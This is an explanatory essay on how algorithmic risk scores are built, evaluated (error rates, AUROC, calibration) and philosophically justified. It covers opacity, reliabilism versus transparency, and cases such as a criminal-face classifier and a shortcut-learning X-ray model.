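# Verifying algorithmic predictions: when they can be trusted and why they still produce unfair outcomes

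## What an algorithmic prediction is and how its faults become unfair outcomes

An algorithmic prediction is a number, which practitioners call a score, that a computer model gives for a person. It usually estimates the probability of a still unknown outcome, for example that a patient will fall ill, a defendant will reoffend, a borrower will stop paying, or a benefit claim is wrong. Doctors, judges, lenders and welfare offices use scores to help decide whom to treat, detain, refuse or investigate.

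This practice raises epistemic concerns about how well the data and the method support the score, and normative concerns about whether it is right to act on the score, given what the action does to the person. Both poorly supported and well-supported scores can lead to unfair treatment, and telling the two cases apart requires some knowledge of how a score is produced.

### From past cases to a decision

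Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay. It starts with records of past borrowers: their income, debts, years in their current job, and what became of each loan. It then has to choose a target variable, the measurable quantity that the model will predict. The lender may care whether a customer can afford the loan, but its records include missed payments and no measure of affordability. It therefore defines default as missing three payments within a year, which means that a borrower who skips meals to keep up the payments counts as a success.

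The next step is to train the model. Logistic regression, one of the oldest and simplest kinds of model, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get a total z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of −1.4 gives about 0.2. Training software adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Neural networks are trained similarly, but they have far more weights, arranged in layers, and a single weight rarely has a plain meaning.

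The finished model takes in a new applicant's details and returns a score. The score affects the applicant only through what the lender does with it. The lender chooses a threshold, flags applicants who score above it, and decides how to treat those it flags. In this example, it refuses them loans. A hospital might instead give flagged patients extra care, and a welfare office might investigate flagged claimants.

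### Right and wrong flags

Suppose the lender tests its model on 1,000 new applicants, with a threshold of 0.2. (The numbers in this example are invented.) For the trial it lends to everyone, whatever their score, because applicants it refused would have no loan to repay or default on, and it couldn't check its predictions about them. A year later, 100 have defaulted.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
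|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Five rates follow from the table:

- The base rate, the share of the group for whom the outcome occurs, is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.
- The true positive rate, the share of defaulters whom the lender flagged, is 70 out of 100, or 70%.
- The false positive rate, the share of repayers whom the lender flagged, is 90 out of 900, or 10%.
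- The false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who repaid, is 90 out of 160, or about 56%.
- The share flagged is 160 out of 1,000, or 16%.

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate count the same 90 people and divide by different totals. The lender can truthfully say that it flags only one good borrower in ten. A flagged applicant can truthfully answer that most people in her position would have repaid. If p is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

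false discovery rate = FPR × (1 − p) / (FPR × (1 − p) + TPR × p),

which here is 0.09 / 0.16. The rarer the outcome, the worse this gets. If only 10 of the 1,000 had defaulted and the true and false positive rates had stayed the same, the lender would have flagged 7 people rightly and 99 wrongly. Plain accuracy hides all of this. The model is right about 880 people in 1,000, while a rule that flags nobody would be right about 900.

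Moving the threshold changes most of these figures without changing the model. If 60 people score above 0.5 and 40 of them default, raising the threshold to 0.5 lowers the false discovery rate to 33% and the true positive rate to 40%. Which threshold is better depends on what the mistakes cost. If a default costs the lender 4,000 and a repaid loan earns it 1,000, refusing a loan pays when 4,000 × score is greater than 1,000 × (1 − score), which means when the score is above 0.2. (This assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that a fifth of people with a score of 0.2 default.) The lender's mistakes cost it 210,000 at a threshold of 0.2 and 260,000 at 0.5, so 0.2 is the better choice for the lender. But this calculation leaves out the harm to the 90 people who are refused but would have repaid, and collecting more data on defaults would not fix that.

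Researchers often grade a model before anyone has picked a threshold, usually with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The trial yields 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the lender knows only whether each person scored below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.5, or above 0.5, then 59,500 pairs are in the right order, 27,200 are ties and 3,300 are in the wrong order, which gives an AUROC of about 0.81. Because only the order counts, halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though every probability would now be wrong. A high AUROC therefore does not show that a score of 0.2 means a 20% chance of default, or that any particular threshold treats people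 acceptably.

### Why nobody can say how the score came about

An applicant whom the lender refuses may get no explanation, because of what philosophers call opacity. The usual definition comes from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, who wrote in 2009 that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that matters for knowing its result. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* points out that opacity, so defined, depends on the person and the time, and can come in degrees. The lender's logistic regression may be opaque to the applicant but quite clear to the statistician who built it. Humphreys also defined a stronger, "essential" opacity, in which the limits of the person's own mind make such knowledge impossible.

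Algorithmic systems can be opaque for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Chesterman (2020), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, distinguishes systems that non-specialists cannot follow, which an expert can explain, from systems that a company keeps secret, which it can be ordered to disclose. Some deep learning systems cannot be explained in any way that a human could understand. A system can also be too large to review even when each part is understandable, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls complexity opacity. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who lacks the explanation. When a bank could find out why it refused someone a credit card but does not tell them, the opacity is "shallow" and a matter of power. It is "standard" when the bank's own analysts do not know either, and "deep" when they could not find out even with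 their best efforts.

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that opacity is less of a technical problem than people suppose. The organisation that uses a model also chooses it, and they write that choosing one people can explain often reduces performance only slightly. Much of the remaining opacity is deliberate. Companies defend it as a way to protect trade secrets or to prevent "gaming", in which applicants adjust their behaviour to get results they do not deserve. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both dangers can be real but argue that the same excuses can cover bias or lack of effort. Their remedy begins with error rates, broken down by group, as a warning sign that should trigger further disclosure. This is a sensible place to begin, since anyone with the scores and outcomes can fill in a table like the lender's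 without looking inside the model.

### Relying on a tool and trusting the people behind it

A good table is a reason to rely on a model, but whether it could ever be a reason to trust one is in dispute. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) compares a burglar who counts on a homeowner leaving at nine every Monday with a patient who counts on the doctor who has treated him for fifteen years. Both rely on someone, but only the patient trusts the person he relies on. The philosopher Annette Baier drew the same distinction using Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who set their day by his habits. They might be disappointed if he slept in, she says, but not "let down by him" (quoted in *Honesty and Its Limits*, 2026).

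According to the accounts that Hatherley surveys, trust requires something beyond regular behaviour, such as goodwill or an obligation, and a model has neither. If it misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, people blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call this requirement an "extra factor" on top of reliance. They treat reliance as a separate problem with two rival answers, transparency and computational reliabilism. The latter is the view that a reliable algorithm justifies belief in its output even if no one can explain it.

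Writers disagree about whether only people can be trusted. The thesis *Trusting as a Moral Act* defends trust in AI systems because their trustworthiness depends partly on how the people behind them represent what they can do. Tumminelli, Caltagirone and colleagues (2025) locate trustworthiness in a network of artefacts and humans. The disagreement matters less to the refused applicant than it might seem, because all of these writers include people in their accounts of trust. She has to find out whether the model predicts well, which the table can help with, and whether the lender reports the table honestly, corrects a mistaken record and answers when she complains. A lender with an excellent model could still fail to do any of those things.

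### A map of the concerns

In 2016 Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues reviewed the literature on the ethics of algorithms and sorted its concerns into six groups. The groups follow the order of events: an algorithm turns data into evidence for a conclusion, the conclusion prompts an action, and the mix of people and software makes it hard to say who is responsible. Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues updated the review in 2021 in *The Ethics of Algorithms*. They searched work published between November 2016 and March 2020, found 4,891 papers, read 118 relevant ones in full and kept all six groups. The main change was in the volume of work, especially on fairness, for which one author they cite had counted up to 21 definitions.

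Three of the concerns are epistemic. Evidence is *inconclusive* when it is too uncertain to justify the action, as when a lender refuses a woman a loan because people with her phone model defaulted slightly more often in a few hundred old records. It is *inscrutable* when people cannot examine how the data led to the conclusion, as when a bank tells an applicant only that the system has decided. It is *misguided* when the data or the setting is wrong for the purpose, as when a rural clinic adopts a research hospital's algorithm, which allots care as if the clinic had the hospital's resources.

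Two more concerns are normative. *Unfair outcomes* include discrimination, as when postcodes stand in for race and a lender rejects more applicants from a minority even though nobody entered their race. *Transformative effects* are slower changes to privacy and autonomy, as when a company profiles a man who discloses almost nothing about himself by drawing inferences from people who resemble him. The sixth concern, *traceability*, belongs to both kinds because it covers the difficulty of finding what caused a harm and who is answerable for it. For example, when ProPublica journalists found an antisemitic audience category in Facebook's advertising system, the company answered that algorithms had created it from what users had entered. Tsamados and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for this practice of distancing oneself from a wrong by blaming the algorithm.

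Epistemic and normative faults overlap, partly because faulty evidence can lead to unfair outcomes. The update discusses stand-ins for race or gender under both misguided evidence and unfair outcomes, and it treats opacity as an epistemic fault in one place but lists it with the normative concerns in another. *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods* (Rehill and Biddle, 2023) examines cases where a human official decides how to act on the evidence. The official can weigh other evidence and other values, and so stop a bad estimate from doing harm. But the estimate also influences what the official believes, and people tend to defer to computer output over their own judgement, which is known as automation bias. A loan officer who doesn't know that more than half the flags are wrong will probably act on a wrong one.

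The map is most useful for separating the two kinds of concern. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI*, which restates the map, notes that an action can be discriminatory solely because of its effect on a protected group, even when the evidence behind it is conclusive, open to scrutiny and well founded. So for any unfair outcome, we can ask whether it comes from bad evidence or would remain if the evidence were good.

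Some cases look like faults of evidence. Women reoffend less often than men, so a model that leaves out gender gives women risk scores that are too high, as Tsamados and colleagues note. Including gender corrects the scores, but it means using a characteristic that the law often protects. Other cases are harder to repair. In the lender's trial, 100 people scored between 0.2 and 0.5, and 30 of them defaulted. Suppose that the lender has made the best use of every record it could properly obtain, and that these scores are as well supported as they can be. If it refuses all 100, it still turns away 70 people who would have repaid, because nobody can tell them apart from the 30 who would default.

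## The philosophical argument over trusting a prediction nobody can explain

A lender can hardly know that its scores are well supported if nobody can follow how the computer arrived at them. Paul Humphreys, who gave opacity its usual definition, compared this problem with checking a mathematical proof. A mathematician can go through a proof, decide which steps matter, and believe the theorem because those steps hold. Humphreys thought nobody could do the same for the computations of modern science, as Durán (2025) recounts in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. A person could in principle examine every step if the computer ran slowly enough, but such computations are useful only because they are fast. In 2004 Humphreys concluded that science had to stop insisting on transparency, but he left open what should replace it.

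Neural networks made the problem worse. People design a network's general architecture, but its internal representations develop during training and need not match any concept a specialist would recognise. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes this as the core of Humphreys's later pessimism about machine learning. Philosophers have offered two main ways to justify believing an output despite this, either by showing how the algorithm produced it or by showing that the algorithm is reliable.

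### Seeing how it works, or knowing that it works

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) defines the transparency view as the claim that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output when someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm really did reach it that way. For a small logistic regression, a statistician can show this directly by printing the weights. For a neural network, the explanation is usually indirect. A second program, such as LIME, fits a simple model that imitates the network for cases close to the one in question. If the network predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as counting for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it.

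The second program needs justifying too. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, point out that a doctor who looks at such a list has no more insight into the program that drew it up than into the original network. That program might leave out important variables or group the data misleadingly, and a third program to explain it would need justifying in turn. The worry has some experimental support. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, cites work in which explanation programs gave intuitively reassuring accounts of untrained networks. The argument is much weaker against a model simple enough to read in full, because no second program is involved. It also does not address what explanation a refused applicant needs to contest the decision.

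Computational reliabilism builds on Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. Most people can't explain how their eyes work, but they are justified in believing what they see in good light. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations in 2018. On their definition, which Schmidt and Blatt (2026) quote in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, a person's belief about a result is justified if it comes from a reliable computational process. Durán's later version covers algorithms in general. It holds that belief in an output is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable algorithmic system, meaning one whose outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. This depends on how the system would perform over the appropriate range of cases, so a month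 of lucky predictions does not make a model reliable.

Nobody can directly observe how a system would perform, so reliabilists need indirect evidence, which they call reliability indicators. Durán and Formanek listed four: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán now sorts a longer list of indicators into three types.

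Technical indicators concern how well people have built, tested and maintained the algorithm. The lender's table of right and wrong flags is one example. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults led to radiation overdoses, did badly on almost every technical indicator. Its makers had not tested the software enough, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to stop a software failure from harming a patient.

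Scientific indicators concern whether the algorithm properly uses existing knowledge in its field. BenevolentAI, a system that links data on diseases, genes and drugs, helped researchers identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a twin system that proposes the same drug from data analysis alone, with no medical theory built in. He argues that researchers shouldn't believe the twin's proposal until they have compared it with existing knowledge and run clinical trials. For the lender, a scientific indicator would be whether three missed payments in a year is a sensible definition of default.

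Social indicators concern whether a wider community examines the outputs and can get them corrected. After the baricitinib announcement, another researcher warned that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against other viruses, and the original team largely accepted the concern. Outside scrutiny can also catch a misunderstanding that good accuracy figures hide. One model accurately predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. Patients with different histories get different care, but physicians tend to assume that such predictions rest on a shared baseline of care. A doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home because of the low score could do serious harm.

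Durán does not say how much each indicator should count, and he admits that they can conflict, so two careful reviewers could examine the same loan model and disagree about whether it is reliable. Grote, Genin and Sullivan argue in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that expert endorsement and a history of good use are informative only where a field has settled how to use such models. Courts and hospitals still disagree about how much weight to give a score, so reliabilism may presuppose the agreement it is supposed to provide.

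### The network that sorted faces

In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built a neural network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had convictions or were wanted for crimes. The network used facial features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth, and reached an AUROC of 0.954.

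Wu and Zhang tried to rule out the obvious alternative explanations, including differences in lighting, angle and clothing. When they retrained the network with the two labels assigned at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. When they changed the architecture and retrained every layer with the real labels, the high accuracy returned. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

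The AUROC of 0.954 measures only how well the network's scores rank people, though Durán takes it to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly. As with the lender, the share of flags that are wrong depends on the threshold and the base rate. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of the people labelled criminal and flags 10% of the others. Among Wu and Zhang's photographs, where about 39% of people had the label, about 15% of the flags would be wrong. In a town of 10,000 people with 100 criminals, the network would flag 90 of the criminals and 990 other people, so about 92% of the flags would be wrong.

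Better figures would not have justified the conclusion. The test with random labels suggests that the network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs, but it does not show what the difference was or whether it had anything to do with crime. The labels record what police and courts did, so at best the network had learned to recognise the kind of person who ends up wanted or convicted. Durán adds that accurate predictions can come from a false theory, as they did in Ptolemy's astronomy, and that researchers can manufacture accuracy by choosing the data and settings that produce it. His main objection is that what counts as a crime, and who commits one, depends on law, psychology and social conditions, and the network contained no information about these.

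Durán uses the case to contrast the two views. In a preprint of the chapter, *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), he promised to show that transparency justifies believing that a given suspect is a criminal, while reliabilism shows that the network is unreliable. The published version says only that transparency "may" justify the belief. In both versions he declines to say which view is better, and he is right to, because the example does not favour reliabilism.

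Wu and Zhang were not arguing from transparency when they cited the network's AUROC. Durán says they were relying on its inner functions, but anyone can compute an AUROC from scores and labels without looking inside the network. Accuracy is one of Durán's own technical indicators, and his article in defence of reliabilism accordingly describes the case as one in which people relied on the wrong reliability indicator. The example refutes only a crude reliabilism based on accuracy alone.

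Transparency might even have caught the mistake. Anyone who learned that the network classified people by the curve of their mouths would have had a good reason to ignore its predictions, and Durán concedes in a footnote that an explanation method could reveal this sort of fault. His definition of transparency obscures this point because it requires only that someone show the path to the output, whether or not that path is sensible. A horoscope would meet that definition if the astrologer showed every step, but few defenders of transparency would conclude that we should believe it.

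The example is also a problem for reliabilists. Suppose the network classified faces correctly 95% of the time in every city where anyone tried it. Its outputs would then be true most of the time, which seems to fit Durán's definition of reliability. Yet he writes that Wu and Zhang lack justification however accurate their network is. He can say so only if the missing connection with knowledge about crime counts against the outputs in itself, and not just because it makes future errors more likely. But then a justified belief requires some reason why the output should be true, which is much of what the defenders of transparency wanted. The two camps are therefore closer than their definitions suggest. Durán and Jongsma list transparency among the reliability indicators and at one point call it necessary, although their main claim is that reliabilism does not require it.

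### Reliable for whom, and reliable enough for what

Schmidt and Blatt argue that reliability belongs to the whole process by which a person forms a belief, including how the person interprets the output. If a robot's camera display reads "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Schmidt and Blatt's main example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects. An officer who doesn't know this could badly misread it in a contaminated laboratory, so the same map can give one officer a justified belief and another an unjustified one.

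Durán had already written that the relevant process includes the setting in which people design, use and maintain the algorithm. Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge this but say he did not work out what follows from it. A paper he co-wrote goes some way towards doing so. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply reliabilism to the person and the AI system together. A patient, say, is justified in believing what a doctor and a model jointly conclude if and only if their way of working together is reliable. One sign of this is complementarity, which means that the pair makes smaller errors than either would alone:

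error of the pair < min(error of the person, error of the model).

Complementarity is weak evidence by itself. If a doctor is wrong in 45% of cases, a model in 40% and the two together in 38%, the pair satisfies the inequality but is still a poor source of diagnoses. The average error rate can also hide groups of patients for whom the pair does worse. Ferrario and colleagues also want other evidence, including error rates by subgroup, training in how the model fails, and records of when users overrode it. This meets most of Schmidt and Blatt's objection, but a hospital that buys a well-tested model still has to find out how well its own staff perform with it.

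Schmidt and Blatt also ask how reliable a system must be. They use a well-known example of a man who drives past his bank on a Friday, sees long queues, and decides to come back on Saturday because he remembers that it opens then. If missing the deposit would cost him a small fine, we may be happy to say he knows the bank will be open. If missing it would be disastrous, we expect him to check the opening hours first, even though his evidence is the same. Philosophers use the term pragmatic encroachment for the idea that practical stakes affect what a person knows or may justifiably believe. If this idea is right, a medical or police system needs a higher rate of true beliefs to count as reliable than a system used for trivial decisions. Perhaps it also needs separate limits for false alarms, missed cases and different social groups.

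Some philosophers reject pragmatic encroachment and say that the stakes affect only what the man should do. The dispute matters little when deciding whether to use a model, because on either view someone about to detain a defendant needs better evidence than someone about to recommend a film.

Most people cannot gather that evidence themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them. The certifiers would have access to a "construction model" that describes the system's main design choices, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt accept that this brings back some transparency, but a certifier who knows nothing about how a system works will have little idea where to look for its errors.

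An algorithm that is accurate on average can also make a rare error too serious to excuse. Humphreys argued that if a normally accurate face-recognition system identifies an innocent person as the suspect in a crime, we may have to stop calling it reliable, even though one mistake barely changes its success rate. Durán replies first by separating random errors from systematic ones. If the algorithm makes the same serious error twice under similar conditions, the error is probably systematic; if not, it may be random. This test would not help much with a typical prediction model. Once trained, such a model usually gives the same output for the same input, so almost any error will recur, whatever caused it.

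Durán traces systematic errors to reliability indicators that are inadequate, incorrect or missing. NarxCare, a system that American doctors use to spot drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. According to Durán, nobody had checked whether the system could distinguish pets' prescriptions from their owner's. That diagnosis is fair, but it came after the harm, when almost any error can be traced to a missing check. A reliabilist who is deciding whether to trust a model needs to identify the missing checks before an error occurs.

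### Right by luck

A model can also give correct answers for reasons that have nothing to do with the question. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a model that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Its developers had taken the images of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another, and the two collections differed in the amount of space above the patients' shoulders. The model used that difference along with signs of disease, and so did very well in testing.

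Vandenburgh compares relying on such a model, even if it stayed accurate in use, to reading the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. The person's belief is true and reasonable, but a minute later the same method would have produced a false one. He concludes that reliability is not enough for knowledge, and that a trustworthy model must put its users in a position to know that its outputs are correct. He adopts a condition that philosophers call safety, which requires the model's output to be true in every similar situation where the model gives that output. The X-ray model fails this condition because a healthy patient who sat a little lower could have received the same diagnosis.

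Safety depends on where people use the model. A model that cannot distinguish Covid from SARS may be safe in a hospital that never sees SARS. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses of Covid are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. But safety does not require every step of the computation to look sensible. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant input y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers "1" when z is above 0.5. If x is 0, then z is 0. If x is 1, then z is 1 or 1.3. An explanation program might well report, correctly, that y influenced the calculation, but the model is never wrong. A suspicious-looking explanation is a reason to test a model on altered cases, and the results should determine whether the model is considered safe.

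Reliabilists can answer that irrelevant features matter only if they make the model less accurate in practice. Durán writes that an output accurate by sheer luck is, by definition, not an error. For diagnoses, Vandenburgh's argument is stronger, because nobody can list in advance all the places where a shortcut based on irrelevant features will stop working. His standard fits forecasts less well, because no lender can know that a particular applicant will default, however good its model is. The lender can know that about a fifth of applicants with her score default, but whether that justifies refusing her is a moral question.

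### When the model changes after the test

The arguments so far assume that the model in use is the one somebody tested, but developers retrain models as patients, record-keeping software and diseases change. Hatherley argues that this creates a further problem, which he calls update opacity. Even experts cannot explain why the current version of a model gives a different output for a case than an earlier version did. For example, a doctor might enter a patient's details and get one diagnosis, then enter the same details for a relevantly similar patient after an update and get another. The same thing can happen to a doctor who works at two hospitals that retrain their copies separately.

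The newer answer isn't necessarily better. Suppose the lender's old model was right about 880 of 1,000 applicants and its new one is right about 900. The new model might correct 60 of the old mistakes and make 40 new ones. One proposed measure, the compatibility score, is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one also gets right, here 840 out of 880, or about 95%. If the 40 applicants harmed by the update heard only that accuracy had risen by two points, they wouldn't know it had harmed them. The update may also affect the lender's staff. Hatherley cites research in which updates disrupted users' sense of when to rely on a model, and users and model together did worse until the users adjusted.

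The usual remedies help only a little. Explanation programs describe only the current version. Developers often fail to update the documentation when they revise a model, and a validation study of the new version measures its average performance but does not explain why its prediction for a particular patient changed. Hatherley considers having developers issue a notice of changes with each update, but doubts that this would be practical for a model that changes every other day.

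Ferrario and colleagues count the handling of updates among their social indicators, including whether users hear about changes and whether their expectations still fit the system. So reliabilism can account for the problem of updates. A finding of reliability then applies to one version of a model and needs renewing when the model changes.

Hatherley has a more general objection. When a doctor and a model disagree, reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, but often nobody knows which that is. The model may do better across the whole population while the doctor does better in the local community or with patients who have a particular disease. The patient belongs to all of these groups, and reliabilism has no rule for choosing which comparison to use.

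### From a justified belief to a justified action

Durán and Jongsma never claimed that a reliable algorithm settles what a doctor should do. Their example is an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in premature babies. To keep the babies safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and many of the babies would never fall ill. Both groups can accept the prediction, and the data support either course.

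The journal published several commentaries on the article. In one, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) agree that a doctor may be justified in believing an algorithm's prediction that a patient has cancer without being justified in giving chemotherapy. They add that in medicine the line between deciding what to believe and deciding what to do is not always clear.

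In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma mostly defend reliabilism as an alternative to transparency, and stress that their list of indicators can be extended, for example with a measure of how uncertain each prediction is. They agree that it is still unclear what role opaque algorithms should play in treatment decisions. They say that doctors are responsible for preventing harm as well as answering for it afterwards. Doctors need not be programmers, in their view, but should at least understand the input data and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. This advice is sensible but hard to follow in the cases where an opaque model would be most useful, because when the model detects something the doctor cannot, a correct output may look unreasonable to her.

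Asking what error rate is acceptable makes the line that Véliz and colleagues found unclear even harder to draw. Anyone who accepts a claim on incomplete evidence may be wrong, and how much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad the error would be. Philosophers of science call this inductive risk. Schmidt and Blatt mention it as a further complication in setting a threshold for reliability, citing Heather Douglas's 2000 work on values in science and Justin Biddle's 2020 article on predicting recidivism.

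In the sepsis case, suppose that early antibiotics prevent the infection, and that a missed infection is k times as bad as a needless course of treatment. By the same reasoning that set the lender's threshold, treating is better when the probability of infection exceeds 1 / (1 + k). If one hospital sets k at 4, its threshold is 0.2. If another sets k at 19, its threshold is 0.05. A baby with a score of 0.1 gets antibiotics only in the second hospital, though both use the same model and the same evidence. Data on infections cannot determine the right value of k. The same is true in a criminal court, where someone has to decide how many people who would not have reoffended it is acceptable to detain to prevent one crime.

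To call an algorithm reliable enough, someone must first decide which errors matter and how much. This is a problem for Durán and Jongsma's view that the epistemology of algorithms comes before their ethics. Ferrario and colleagues come close to admitting that reliability depends on such a decision, since one of their signs of reliability is whether the balance between missed cases and false alarms reflects the field's standards for acceptable error. But a field's professionals largely set those standards, while patients and defendants bear the consequences of most errors.

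Developers can keep some value judgments out of a prediction by having the model report only a probability and leaving the threshold to whoever makes the decision. They still have to choose what counts as an infection or a reoffence, and judge when the model is accurate enough to release. But the most important choice, the threshold, is now in the open, where a parent or a defence lawyer can challenge it. For that argument to be about the right number, about one in ten babies with a score of 0.1 must actually develop the infection.

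## Mathematical guarantees for predictions: calibration, coverage and proofs to outsiders

Nobody can check whether a particular baby had a 10% risk of infection, because she either falls ill or stays well, and both outcomes are compatible with that risk. Gopalan and Hu (2025) start from this difficulty in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of recent theory. They write p*(x) for the true probability of the outcome for a person with record x. Observers see only whether the outcome occurred, not p*(x).

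Developers usually train a model to make the average squared difference between outcomes and scores as small as possible. That average has two components:

average of (outcome − score)² = average of (p* − score)² + average of (outcome − p*)².

If p* is an applicant's true probability of default, the average of (p* − score)² is the model's error, and the average of (outcome − p*)² comes from chance, which no model can remove. The lender can measure only the sum of the two from the data. If the lender gives every applicant a score of 0.1 and a tenth of them default, the sum is 0.09. If each applicant really had a 10% chance of defaulting, the scores are perfect and all of the 0.09 comes from chance. But all of it is the model's error if each applicant's record already determined whether she would default.

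### What a calibrated score guarantees

Since one outcome reveals so little, any guarantee has to cover many people at once. A model is calibrated if, for every score v that it gives,

E[y | p(x) = v] = v,

where p(x) is the score for a person with record x, y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, and E stands for the average. Among days with a 60% forecast of rain, for example, it rains on 60%.

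Gopalan and Hu show why this is useful with the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her loss is 0.1 if she carries it on a dry day and 0.9 if she is without it in the rain. By the same reasoning that set the lender's threshold, she should carry it whenever the true chance of rain is at least 0.1. She doesn't know that chance, but she can apply the same rule to a calibrated forecast. On days with a forecast of 0.3, it rains 30% of the time, so her average loss is 0.07 if she carries the umbrella and 0.27 if she leaves it at home. No other rule based on the forecast alone would do better. Gopalan and Hu prove that this holds for any decision and any losses, but only for calibrated forecasts.

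*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) sums up the guarantee as "no surprises" and "no regrets". The decision maker's average losses match what the forecast led her to expect, and she could not have reduced them by using the same forecast differently. The lender's threshold of 0.2 relied on this guarantee. But the guarantee protects the lender, not the refused applicant, and it holds only on average over many decisions.

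Calibration is also easy to achieve with a useless model. If the lender gives all 1,000 applicants a score of 0.1 and 100 of them default, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but their AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of applicants is tied. The two measures therefore detect different faults. Halving every score, for example, ruins the calibration but doesn't change the AUROC.

Calibration also does not single out one correct score for each person. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecaster may put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and another at 30%. Both can be calibrated because each averages over a different set of days. Similarly, an applicant who hears that her risk is 0.3 learns that about 30% of the people this model scores at 0.3 default. An equally well calibrated model might have grouped her with different people.

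### Measuring how far off the scores are

No real model is perfectly calibrated, so people who check models need a measure of the error. The most popular is the expected calibration error (ECE),

ECE = E | E[y | p(x)] − p(x) |.

The ECE is the absolute gap between each score and the share of people with that score for whom the outcome occurred, averaged over everyone. Suppose the lender's model gives 1,000 applicants one of three scores. Among the 840 who score 0.05, the expected number of defaults is 42, but 30 occur. Among the 100 who score 0.3, 30 are expected and 30 occur. Among the 60 who score 0.6, 36 are expected and 40 occur. The gaps of 12, 0 and 4 add up to 16 people in 1,000, so the ECE is 0.016.

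The ECE can change enormously when the scores hardly change. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common kinds of people, one for whom the outcome never occurs and one for whom it always does. A model that gives everyone 0.5 is calibrated, so its ECE is 0. If the first kind's score drops to 0.499 and the second's rises to 0.501, the model becomes slightly better, but its ECE jumps to 0.499, because the outcome never occurs at 0.499 and always occurs at 0.501.

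In practice, analysts sort the scores into buckets and round each score to the middle of its bucket. With ten equal buckets, the two kinds of people fall on either side of the boundary at 0.5, so their scores become 0.45 and 0.55, and the ECE is 0.45. With eleven, both kinds fall in the middle bucket and the ECE is 0. The example is extreme, but it shows why anyone who reports an ECE should also report how they chose the buckets, and preferably choose them before seeing the results.

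The calculation also fails without buckets, because each score may then have only one outcome to compare it with. Suppose 1,000 applicants all have different scores close to 0.1, and the scores are perfectly calibrated. About a tenth of the applicants would have a gap of about 0.9 between score and outcome, and the rest a gap of about 0.1, so the measured error would be about 0.18 when the true error is 0. Gopalan and colleagues point out that, in general, no finite number of cases is enough to estimate the ECE reliably.

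Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, call the ECE "irreparably problematic" and use a measure that needs no buckets. They sort people by score, find the range of scores where the sum of outcomes minus scores is furthest from zero, and divide that sum by the total number of people. In the lender's case, that range contains only the 840 applicants with a score of 0.05, and the result is 12 / 1,000 = 0.012.

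They then compare the result with what chance would produce. If n people have scores s, the noise level is

σ = √(sum of s × (1 − s)) / n,

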